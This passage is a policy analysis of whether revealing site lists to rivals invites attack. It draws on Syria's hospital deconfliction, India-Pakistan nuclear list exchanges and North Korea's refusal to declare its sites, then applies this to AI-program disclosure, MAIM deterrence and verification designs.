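Physicians for Human Rights, an American group, confirmed 595 attacks on at least 350 health facilities in Syria's civil war between March 2011 and February 2020. It accuses the Syrian and Russian governments of bombing hospitals as a strategy. In 2014 the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, set up an arrangement called deconfliction. Aid organizations could give OCHA the coordinates of their hospitals, schools and offices, and OCHA would pass them to the armed forces operating nearby so that they wouldn't hit these sites by mistake.

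*Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, Hamza's case study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reproduces much of what a UN Board of Inquiry found in 2020 about attacks on these facilities. Participation in deconfliction was voluntary, and at the time OCHA forwarded the facilities' coordinates without checking them to the designated recipients: Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition. OCHA did not write to the Syrian government directly because it expected Russia, Syria's ally, to share the information. The Board could not establish whether Syria ever received it.

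The Board's findings on four of the sites show who had received the coordinates before each attack.

| Site | OCHA sent coordinates | Recipient | Attack in 2019 | Likely attacker, according to the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health center | January 2019 | Russia | 3 May | Syrian government (highly probable) |
| Kafr Nabutha health center | March 2018 | Russia | Probably 1 and 7 May | Syrian government and its allies (plausible) |
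| Ariha child protection center | September 2018 | Russia | 28 July | Syrian government, its allies or both (highly probable) |
| Nayrab refugee camp | April 2018 | The coalition and Turkey | 14 May | Opposition groups or the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (probable) |

The Board also thought it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had attacked a hospital and a school, according to Small Wars Journal. For Rakaya and Ariha, it stressed that it had too little evidence for a conclusive finding. Syria did not answer repeated requests for a visit, Courthouse News reported, and the full 185-page report remained confidential. Critics thought the Board too cautious about Russia. The New York Times had already published Russian pilots' radio messages and other evidence that Russian planes bombed four hospitals in 12 hours in May 2019, but Just Security noted that the Board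 attributed no responsibility to Russia. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* criticizes the Board above all for passing over the UN's own role.

The coordinates that OCHA sent to Russia for Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha were accurate. But the Board did not establish that Russia gave them to whoever planned the attacks, or that the planners used them, so it did not show that the list contributed to any attack. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the attacks came about four to fourteen months after OCHA sent the coordinates. The Syrian government's offensive around Kafr Nabutha, which began in late April 2019, better explains why bombs fell there in May.

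The pattern of damage is just as hard to interpret. Two days before the attack on the Rakaya center, two barrel bombs fell on the village, one of them about 100 meters from the building. In Ariha, a bomb fell 50 meters from the center one day and another two or three meters away the next. Attackers aiming at the centers might have missed and tried again, but a general bombardment of the area could also have produced these results. The Nayrab camp suggests that a place can come under fire even when its likely attackers were never given its coordinates, because the Board had no sign that the coordinates had reached the armed groups in the area.

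A better test would compare hospitals on the list with unlisted hospitals in the same districts and months, which would require OCHA's confidential records. Suppose a comparison without that matching found that attackers hit 20 of 100 listed hospitals and 10 of 100 others. The list might have doubled the danger, or the hospitals closest to the fighting might have been the most eager to join.

The recipients had made no clear promise about the sites. The Board found that nobody had systematically asked them to acknowledge the coordinates or accept that the sites were humanitarian, although Just Security describes the sites as places that Russia, Syria, Turkey and the coalition had agreed not to target. The laws of war protected the hospitals regardless. UN News (2020) reported that UN secretary-general António Guterres said the warring parties had failed to meet their obligations under those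 laws. Syria claimed that terrorist groups had taken over every health facility in Idlib province and that the facilities had lost their protection. The Board found nothing to support that claim at the Rakaya center, which was treating patients.

The Board nevertheless recommended that OCHA share the coordinates more widely, sending them directly to all parties, including the Syrian government, unless an aid organization objected for security reasons. That makes sense if the list is mainly a legal notice, because a government that has confirmed receiving a hospital's coordinates cannot later say it didn't know the building was a hospital. But an aid organization that expects the government to bomb hospitals deliberately gains little from such a notice, except perhaps evidence for a later trial. Russia withdrew from the arrangement in June 2020, a few months after the Board's findings came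 out.

### India and Pakistan: lists with a promise attached

During the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. On 31 December 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The agreement covers power and research reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. Each government must tell the other the latitude and longitude of these sites every 1 January and whenever something changes, but it does not have to describe the work done there.

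The two governments exchanged their first lists in January 1992, the year after the agreement took effect. On 1 January 2026, Pakistan gave its list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad and India gave its list to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). It was the 35th consecutive annual exchange (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026). The exchange went ahead even though relations had been frozen since four days of fighting in May 2025, according to RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026).

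During that fighting India struck several Pakistani air bases, and rumors spread that it had also hit a suspected nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied this, and nobody has confirmed an attack on a nuclear site by either side. Outsiders could not have been sure that an attack on the Kirana Hills would break the agreement, because they don't know whether the site was on Pakistan's secret list or whether the agreement's definition covers weapons stores.

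A government cannot reliably keep a promise to spare a site it doesn't know about, so each side has a reason to list its sites. But listing a secret plant reveals it to the country most likely to attack it, and a government may decide that secrecy protects the plant better. NTI notes that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete and that the agreement has no compliance measures. The lists probably consist mostly of large plants that the other side already knew about, in which case they are of little extra use for targeting.

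The agreement may have helped prevent attacks, but there are other good explanations. Neither country had bombed the other's nuclear plants before 1992 either. Both openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so each has had reason to fear a devastating response. Fallout from a damaged reactor could also drift back over the attacker's population. India has proposed extending the agreement to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has always refused. Still, the exchange shows that hostile governments can hold each other's lists through several crises and a short war without any known harm.

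### North Korea: the list that Kim would not give

At a summit in Singapore in June 2018, President Trump promised North Korea security guarantees, and its leader, Kim Jong Un, committed to the "complete denuclearization" of the Korean peninsula. American officials wanted North Korea to start by giving a detailed written account of its warheads, missiles and nuclear plants. Kile's *North Korea–United States nuclear diplomacy* reports that Kim repeatedly refused to do so without a permanent peace treaty, because the account would give an enemy a list of targets. Khrushchev had made a similar argument to Eisenhower. Kile's only source for Kim's reasoning is a July 2018 Newsweek report, though The Korea Post also attributed the argument to North Korea in early 2019.

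Other accounts give a different reason for North Korea's refusal to provide a nuclear list. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asked Kim for at least part of the list in Pyongyang on 7 October 2018, according to unnamed officials quoted in a Japanese newspaper report, republished as Asia News Network's *North Korea playing hardball with nuclear weapons list* (2018). Kim reportedly replied that without mutual trust the United States would call the list untrustworthy and demand another, and "we would end up having a battle". Moon Chung-in, an adviser to South Korea's president, had recently heard a senior North Korean refuse to provide a list because of American hostility, according to SGGP's *N. Korea unwilling to provide nuclear list due to U.S. hostility*.

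Moon thought both concerns were real. He told Kim and Kim (2018), in *There's no way out if US sees North Korea through its frame*, that a list would leave the regime defenseless while relations were hostile. He added that the United States believed North Korea had 60 to 65 warheads and would never accept a list that declared fewer. A more secure way of handing over the list might relieve Kim Jong Un's fear of attack but would not make the list more believable. Kim had reason to worry about disbelief, since Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by 1998 and could not convince anyone that it had.

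A partial list might have made matters worse. Outside experts expected North Korea to have 100 to 200 sites to declare (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*). Suppose there were 150, and the United States already knew of 60, but North Korea could not tell which 60. A complete list would give the United States 90 new targets. If North Korea instead declared 60 sites chosen at random, the United States would already know about 24 of them. The other 36 would be new targets, and the 36 known sites missing from the list would look like cheating. North Korea could reduce both problems by first declaring famous sites such as Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, but those would do the least to reassure Washington.

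The United States gradually softened its demand for a complete list. Sanders-Zakre's *Planned U.S.-North Korea Talks Postponed* reports that Vice President Mike Pence said in November 2018 that a second summit could go ahead without the list but had to produce a plan for disclosing it. In January 2019 the American envoy, Stephen Biegun, asked for the declaration only "at some point". The summit in Hanoi the next month broke down mainly because Trump and Kim disagreed over sanctions.

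The United States did not attack North Korea after Kim refused to provide the list, but there is little reason to think that withholding it prevented an attack. The United States had threatened North Korea in 2017 and had not attacked it then either. North Korea had nuclear weapons, and its artillery could reach Seoul. American analysts were also finding undeclared missile bases without North Korea's help. The episode helps explain how a threatened government sees a demand for a list, but it does not show what an attacker would have done with one.

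### Motives, promises and the power to retaliate

| | Iraq | Syria | India and Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the recipient have a motive to attack? | Yes, the United States wanted Saddam gone | Yes, Russia was fighting on the Syrian government's side | Yes, at least during crises | Possibly, though it was negotiating |
| Was the information new? | Some of it, especially about the guards | Unknown | Probably little of it | Much of it would have been |
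| Was there a promise not to attack? | No | Only the general laws of war were clear | Yes, for the sites covered | Only a general offer of security guarantees |
| Could the discloser retaliate? | Very little | No, aid organizations ran the sites | Yes, openly with nuclear weapons since 1998 | Yes, with nuclear weapons and artillery |
| What happened? | Bombing that included units under investigation | Attacks on several listed sites | No confirmed attack on a listed site | No list and no attack |

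Attacks followed where the recipient was already hostile and the people who supplied the information could not retaliate. Iran's declared enrichment plants, which Israel and the United States bombed in 2025, roughly fit this pattern, although Iran could and did fire missiles in return. India and Pakistan have not attacked the nuclear sites they list for each other, but their explicit promise not to, their equal obligations, and lists that probably contain few surprises might each explain this as well as their nuclear weapons do. Their case therefore doesn't show that the power to retaliate makes disclosure safe.

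It is also hard to tell how much a promise to spare a site protects it by itself. In Syria, a legal duty to spare hospitals did not stop governments from attacking buildings they said were no longer hospitals. India and Pakistan avoid part of that problem because each country's list names the places the other has promised to spare. But neither government has had to choose between keeping the promise and suffering a serious military loss, so nobody knows whether either would keep it then.

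The four cases cannot show how often disclosure leads to attack. They are well known because somebody bombed the sites, quarreled over the list or exchanged it publicly. States have declared many ordinary nuclear plants to the IAEA, and these rarely make the news because nobody attacks them. The cases also lack a common unit for measuring a rate, which could be the share of hospitals hit, the share of countries attacked or the number of attacks per year. North Korea disclosed nothing, so it should be left out of any such rate.

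Even the long record of India and Pakistan is consistent with a wide range of risks. If the chance of an attack on a listed site had been 5% each year, independent of other years, there would have been about a 17% chance (0.95³⁴) of no attack in the 34 years from 1992 through 2025. The record therefore cannot rule out a risk large enough to worry any government. Measuring the effect of listing sites would also require knowing how often attackers hit similar sites that had not been disclosed.

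## When does disclosure make sabotage more likely, and when less?

Theory is no better than the historical cases at showing how often disclosure leads to attack, but it can identify what makes an attack more or less likely. A disclosure lowers the risk of sabotage if it reduces the rival's wish to attack by more than it improves the rival's chance of success.

### A bargaining model of inspection

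Arms are expensive, so two hostile states could usually both gain by agreeing to build fewer of them, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also make them easier to attack. They find the common explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete because such inspections could show that a state is complying.

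Their model has two players, an arming state and a monitoring state. The arming state can pay to develop a new weapon and has some chance of success in each period. The monitoring state can offer concessions in return for restraint, or it can take a costly action such as an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. Preventive sabotage is also a costly action of this kind. If the arming state stays closed, the monitoring state has only spies and satellites to detect cheating. If the arming state opens up, the monitoring state is more likely to detect cheating but may also do better in a war.

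A deal must first deter cheating. Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm, *λ* the chance that the attempt succeeds in one period, *S* the most the cheater could lose if the deal collapsed, *G* its gain from having the weapon, and *k* the cost of trying. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, honesty pays when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

The bracketed term is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the weapon works or because inspectors catch a failed attempt. If, for example, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, and an attempt has a 10% chance of success, inspectors must detect at least 44% of failed attempts. If the chance rises to 15% and nothing else changes, they must detect at least 76%. A technology that a state can develop quickly in secret therefore requires much closer inspection.

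The deal must also be safe for the state that opens up. The monitoring state can walk away and attack using what it has learned, and the arming state can expel the inspectors and then arm. A deal can last only if what the two states could expect to get by walking away adds up to no more than the value of peace. More openness makes an attack more worthwhile for the monitoring state, so openness has a maximum safe level as well as a minimum convincing one. An agreement with inspections is possible when the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

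Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing militarily useful, a deal would always be possible, even over a decisive weapon that one side could build quickly. That is encouraging for AI, where the stakes may be extremely high, but two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that inspectors may miss cheating but never mistake honest work for it. Frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. The second is that a state announces its new weapon at once in order to bargain with it. A state that had built a decisive AI might keep quiet until it was safe from sabotage, so inspectors would have to find the program before it was finished.

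### How well the model fits the record

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, the "bareness of the cupboard" that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of. The cabinet feared that France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, would see that the guarantee was worth little.

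In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to look for intermediate-range missiles. American officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections and Soviet leaders decided that inspections were less dangerous than they had thought, because their generals seemed to be using secrecy mostly to hide waste and incompetence. A government may therefore overestimate the danger of disclosure if it relies on officials who have other reasons to want secrecy.

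Coe and Vaynman also use Iraq as an example, where inspections threatened Saddam Hussein's own security, and conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this problem. That is a bold claim, since removing him was already official US policy. They add that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure includes all spending in those races, so it does not measure how much spending better inspections could have prevented.

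### Why AI is a hard technology to inspect

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* compares 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, a violation can pass for ordinary business, so inspectors have to look more closely. Close inspection is more dangerous when the technology is widely used, because it can also reveal weaknesses in other forces and industries.

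| | Military use easy to recognize | Military use hard to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, but tolerable ones |
| **Wide use** | Warships and aircraft: little inspection or none | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no deals |

Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones would also learn how the country could produce military drones in wartime. A rival could use that knowledge to choose targets or plan sabotage. The United States faced a similar problem in 1984, when the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons. Almost any maneuverable spacecraft might be a weapon, and inspections would have exposed other American space systems.

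Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to combine both difficulties. Military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and an inspector who examined their code might learn about the many other products and weapons that use the same code. They doubt that states can limit military AI by treaty, and instead suggest rules on how states use it. They concede that under such rules, states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for many uses of AI, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears a rival's permanent supremacy.

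Their forecast may be too pessimistic for a limit on the largest training runs, which would apply to chips in large buildings and not to every military use of software. But even this narrow limit would leave the inspected sites exposed. Vaynman and Volpe explain that states accept nuclear inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the armed forces, so a visit reveals little about other weapons. They acknowledge that the visits could help an adversary target the plants themselves. Coe and Vaynman thought that Iran took little risk when it opened its centrifuge plants to close monitoring in 2015, because inspectors would learn few other secrets there. Ten years later, Israel and the United States bombed the plants. A preventive attacker wants to destroy the inspected program itself, so separating it from the country's other forces protects only those other forces.

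### How much reassurance is enough?

A simple calculation illustrates how much a disclosure must calm a rival to be worth making. Let *a* be the chance that the rival attacks and *s* the chance that an attack disables the program. The chance of losing the program to an attack is then *a* × *s*. If losing the program would be equally harmful with or without the disclosure, disclosing helps only if it lowers *a* × *s*.

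Suppose *a* is 20% and *s* is 50%, so the risk is 10%. A disclosure that raises *s* to 80% must bring *a* below 12.5% to reduce the risk, because 12.5% of 80% is 10%. If the rival already knew the site and *s* was 75%, the same disclosure would only have to bring *a* below 18.75%. In general, the risk falls only if the new *a* is less than the old *a* multiplied by the old *s* and divided by the new *s*.

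| What the rival knew beforehand | *s* before | *s* after | *a* must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little about the site | 50% | 80% | 12.5% |
| The site | 75% | 80% | 18.75% |
| Only that one of ten sites will host a decisive run | 2.5% | 80% | 0.625% |

The last row uses the earlier example in which a government disclosed training dates, a staff list and a supply record. No plausible amount of goodwill would outweigh the help that combination gives saboteurs.

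The calculation also shows a limitation of added targeting value, the rise in *s* in percentage points. Rises from 75% to 80% and from 5% to 10% both add five points, but to offset this, the reassurance must cut the chance of attack by only a sixteenth in the first case and by half in the second. A well-hidden program should therefore be more careful than an exposed one about a disclosure with the same added targeting value.

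Nobody can measure *a* or *s* with this precision for a real program. Still, an official who proposes a disclosure can be asked for rough estimates of both. A proposal that discusses only the reassurance leaves out half the calculation.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

A rival that learns how to attack successfully may be more willing to try. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *q* that the program is dangerous and a probability *s* that an attack would succeed. It expects to lose *H* if a dangerous program succeeds, and to lose *C* through retaliation and other harm if it attacks. Attacking looks worthwhile if *q* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*. Let *H* be 100 and *C* be 20. With *q* and *s* both at 50%, the expected benefit is 25, so the rival attacks. If a disclosure lowers *q* to 30% but raises *s* to 80%, the benefit is 24, and the rival still attacks. With *q* at 30%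 and *s* at only 60%, the benefit would be 18, and the rival would hold back.

A disclosure may also confirm a rival's fears. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a program is close to the AGI threshold, and would attack if it put the chance above 40%. Without more information, it waits. A full and honest disclosure would settle the matter and, by the rival's own estimate, have a 30% chance of leading it to attack. A more nervous rival with the same estimate, which attacks when the chance is above 20%, would attack without the disclosure, so the disclosure cuts the chance of attack from certainty to 30%. Openness is therefore most useful when a rival is about to act on suspicion, and it can be harmful when the rival is uneasy but willing to wait.

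This reasoning depends on whose interests count. Supporters of MAIM want rivals to stop dangerous programs, so they might regard an attack on such a program as MAIM working as intended. The government that runs the program will disagree and may prefer to disclose nothing. But if those running harmless programs routinely disclose what they are doing, rivals will grow suspicious of anyone who does not, and secrecy will offer less protection.

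Precise information can also change the amount of damage, by replacing an attack on many sites with an attack on one. Suppose a rival knows that one of ten sites is decisive but not which one. It would have to hit all ten, and there is a 5% chance that it would risk the war this might start. Once it knows the site, it needs to hit only that one, and the chance that it attacks rises to 15%. If every strike succeeds, the expected number of damaged sites falls from 0.5 to 0.15, but the decisive site is three times as likely to be hit.

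### The argument over visibility

MAIM depends on states recognizing a rival's dangerous project in time to sabotage it, and much of the debate since 2025 has been about whether they could.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state might miss a decisive advance or mistakenly attack a harmless project. For example, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and take it for a push toward superintelligence. Chips and data centers are an unreliable guide to progress because a better algorithm can achieve the same result with less hardware, which is why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Progress might also come in sudden jumps, or at several laboratories at once. If each side expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success, both have a reason to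 attack first.

Spying could reduce uncertainty about a rival's progress, but spies can also steal the rival's methods, which would increase tension. That is an argument for voluntary disclosure. What the states disclose also matters. Algorithms, model designs and more efficient uses of data may reveal more about a program's progress than its buildings do, and they do not tell an attacker where to strike. But they are also among a company's most valuable secrets, so disclosing them might help the rival catch up.

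*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, which later published the draft treaty, finds the theory circular. A state is meant to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it cannot credibly threaten to punish an activity it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. It could instead make a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, but the other side might well resist that as blackmail.

MIRI also raises the difficulty that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A finished model can also gain abilities when its developers refine it or connect it to new tools. An honest disclosure might therefore be out of date within months, but any address it contained would still be correct. The essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals can monitor those activities more easily,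 so an agreement on them might require fewer new disclosures, though it would also delay some of AI's benefits.

The same essay gives reasons to doubt that *s* is high. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the author had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' programs but never stopped them. The author admits that this is a small sample, and players in a game may repair imaginary damage more easily than engineers could repair a real data center. But if sabotage only delays a program, a list of targets is less dangerous than it seems, and the threat MAIM depends on is also weaker than it seems.

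Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast AI with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. They write that the United States could agree with China on warning signs and verification, and perhaps even leave its AI deliberately vulnerable. Alternatively, it could threaten massive retaliation, protect its data centers and make it hard for China to judge "where and how to strike". They consider secrecy and protection risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without close coordination.

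A reader defending MAIM in a comment on their article suggested that states might agree to disclose how much computing power they have, where it is and what it is doing, and also agree not to protect it heavily. A government that did both would be deliberately raising *s*, so the arrangement would be safe for it only if *a* fell a long way.

RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and that even a credible threat might not stop a program. A state that halts its program to avoid sabotage gives up nearly as much as it would lose in an attack, so it may continue and take the risk.

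In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend the theory against its critics. They argue that the danger of mistaken attacks comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They expect AI-run research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They add that threats need not be precise to deter, and that a minor act of sabotage can itself warn the other side that it has gone too far. They want projects to remain "visible and vulnerable" because a secret, heavily protected race would cause panic.

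A program's vulnerability can make a rival less likely to attack it, an effect the simple calculation leaves out. A state confident it could still stop a program next month has less reason to attack today and can wait for better evidence. If it sees the program moving into bunkers, it may decide to attack while it still can. So a rise in *s* might lower *a*. But the effect lasts only as long as the rival believes it will have another chance, and it would weaken as a decisive training run neared its end.

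Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is discouraging for a government deciding what to disclose, because regular inspections did not protect Iran's enrichment plants. Defenders of MAIM could reply that enriching uranium close to weapons grade is the kind of activity deterrence is meant to prevent. In that case, the example supports disclosure for programs that stay well short of such activity, and gives other programs a reason to hide.

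In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney put the chance that MAIM would delay American AI by at least six months at about 25%. He multiplied three estimates of his own: 70% that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60% that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and 60% that the United States would back down. He treats these as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

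For those who favor MAIM, Delaney suggests that AI companies stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of what the companies were doing and could more easily stop a program by hacking it, which would make a missile strike less likely. But companies can't weaken security only for rivals who just want to look, so a thief could also steal the model.

Other RAND work proposes ways to reduce the damage an attack can do. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the systems that support AI more resilient. In the example above, if resilience kept *s* at 40% even after a disclosure, the risk would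 fall from 10% to 8% without any change in the rival's intentions. The disclosure would then not need to reassure anyone to be safe. Supporters of MAIM object that a rival that fears losing its power to stop the program may attack before the improvements are finished. The order in which a state builds resilience and offers reassurance could therefore matter a great deal.

### A frightened rival and a determined one

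All of this assumes that information can change the rival's mind. A frightened rival attacks because it believes a program may be dangerous, so evidence that the program is harmless removes the motive to attack. A determined rival wants to weaken the other country or overthrow its government, whatever the program is doing. Disclosure cannot lower *a* for such a rival, so any increase in *s* only harms the disclosing state.

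Disclosure can make a frightened rival less likely to attack, as West Germany's experience in the 1960s illustrates. Vaynman and Volpe recount that the Soviet Union feared West Germany would build nuclear weapons, while West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. But the officials also recognized that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack. This is evidence only of what the officials expected, and attacking a NATO member would have been very dangerous for Moscow anyway. In Iraq, by contrast, a clean inspection report would not have satisfied everyone in Washington who wanted Saddam gone.

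A government usually cannot be sure whether its rival is determined or frightened. Suppose a determined rival has a 90% chance of attacking with or without a disclosure, while a frightened rival's chance falls from 20% to 5% after one. Suppose also that the disclosure raises *s* from 50% to 80%.

| | Risk before disclosure | Risk after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Determined rival | 45% | 72% |
| Frightened rival | 10% | 4% |

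The disclosure raises the risk by 27 percentage points if the rival is determined and lowers it by 6 if the rival is frightened, so it is worth making only if the chance that the rival is determined is below 6/33, or about 18%. If the disclosure left *s* at 50%, it would not raise the risk from a determined rival and would still lower the risk from a frightened one, so the government would not need to know which it faced.

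The rival's requests may indicate whether it wants reassurance or is looking for targets. A frightened government should be willing to say what evidence would satisfy it, and to accept proof that a site is harmless without seeing the building's plans. It may also offer comparable information about its own program. A government that keeps asking about staff movements or repair times deserves more suspicion, because those details reveal little about whether the program is dangerous. These signs are unreliable, since a badly frightened state may distrust any summary and demand every detail, and a state looking for targets can act reasonably for as long as that is useful.

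A rival's intentions can also change. One that sincerely wants reassurance this year may have new leaders next year, or may fall so far behind that it sees any further progress as a threat. It will still have everything it learned from earlier disclosures, and could then use it to plan sabotage.

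## Can a state reassure a rival without giving it a target list?

The ideal disclosure would reassure a rival without improving its chance of a successful attack, now or later. Researchers have proposed several designs with this aim, but all reveal something useful to an attacker, and some need equipment that nobody has built.

### Totals and late reports

The simplest design is for a state to declare only totals. It might say that it has a million AI chips without revealing where they are, much as the superpowers exchanged totals under SALT II. A rival could partly check the figure against production and sales. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners.

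If a state discloses only its total number of chips, an attacker doesn't learn where they are, but a rival may learn that some are missing from its own count. For example, if the state declares a million chips and the rival can account for only 800,000 from satellite images, it knows that 200,000 are somewhere else and may start looking for them. The total also doesn't show how the state uses its chips, so it reassures a rival only if there are too few for a decisive training run. The United States and China each have far more than that. If the 1.12 million chips in China were all as fast as an H100, they could do eleven runs of 10²⁷ operations at once in about four months. Governments could exchange totals immediately, but they would learn little about each other's intentions.

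A state can also delay reporting facts that go out of date, such as training dates. Harack and colleagues note that the state under inspection generally prefers a long delay and the inspector a short one. A delay shortens the time a rival has to attack, but it shortens the time to object by the same amount. If a run takes 120 days and the state reports each day's work 30 days later, the rival learns of the run on day 30 and has 90 days to object or attack. If the delay is 150 days, the rival learns of the run a month after it has ended, too late to do either.

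Harack and colleagues describe a possible way around this problem. Hardware in the data center would encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each side. The owner could not use the model until tests showed that it complied with the agreement and the rival handed over its key. The owner could therefore keep the dates of the training run secret until it ended, and would gain nothing by training a forbidden model. But the rival might withhold its key for some unrelated reason, leaving the owner unable to use a very expensive model. The rival would also have to trust that no unencrypted copy had left the data center.

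The closest existing technology is confidential computing, which hides code and data even from the machine's operator. Nvidia sells chips with this feature, but it did not design the version in its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Under an AI treaty, the attacker might be a government operating the chips in its own building.

### Leaving the list with a third party

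A state could instead give its full declaration to a neutral custodian, who would keep it from the rival and answer only agreed questions about it. But the declaration could leak. Suppose it lists 20 sites and the government thinks there is a 10% chance that it will reach an attacker. On average, the government would lose the secrecy of two sites, fewer than the five it might show inspectors, but a leak would expose all 20 at once. If the declaration also included staff and training dates, the attacker could combine them with the site list.

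Harack and colleagues propose that a data center in a neutral country hold a state's records only while a rival's tests are run on them. Both sides would inspect and approve the center's hardware. The state would send encrypted records of its AI work, the rival would send its tests, and neither would see what the other had sent. Software would run the tests and give both sides the results, and the center would then delete the records in a way that both could verify. The rival would learn whether the work complied, but it might also infer from the arrival of a large set of records that a training run had recently ended.

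This design would fail badly if the hardware had a flaw that only one side knew about. Several centers in different countries could check each other's results, but each would be another place where secrets might leak. Harack and colleagues know of no system that fully meets their standard, though they think existing hardware could come close. Scher and Thiergart say it would be hard to create computing facilities that both sides trust. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed small trusted clusters among the infrastructure that verification would need.

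### Louis Sohn's zones

A state can also open one part of its country to full inspection and keep the rest closed. Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, described such a plan in March 1961. Each country would distribute its arms over ten equal territories, and the other would choose one for total disarmament under full inspection. Sohn thought the plan might satisfy the Soviet demand that inspection grow only in proportion to disarmament, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*.

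The plan gave a country good reason to spread its weapons evenly, since a country that concentrated them in one territory might lose a large share of them. It also limited inspectors to the chosen territory and kept them out of the other nine. What they learned would soon be of little use to an attacker, because the weapons there would be gone.

Britain told the Geneva disarmament conference in March 1962 that Sohn's idea of inspection by sampling held "considerable promise", and the United States offered to present detailed plans. By 11 April the Soviet delegation had not responded, according to Hansard (1962), the record of the British parliament.

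Khrushchev gave his objections on 25 July to Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, whose report appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and the Americans knew where they were, so they could arrange to inspect them all. Thompson answered that if the first stage cut arms by 30%, inspectors could enter only 30% of the zones.

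Thompson's answer is weak if the Americans pick the zones. If all the bases are in three of ten zones, a rival that knows which three can choose them and see every base. A fair draw of three zones would have only a 1 in 120 chance of selecting the same three. Drawing the zones at random would therefore have protected the Soviet Union better than Sohn's plan as the Crimson reported it, in which the other country chose the zones.

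A draw would not have answered Khrushchev's other objection, that the Americans could not know what a 30% cut was without knowing the Soviet total. If the weapons were evenly spread, even the count from a single zone would have given the Americans a good estimate of that total. Thompson thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about concealing how weak he was. Zones can hide where weapons are, but they offer little protection to a state that mainly wants to hide how few it has.

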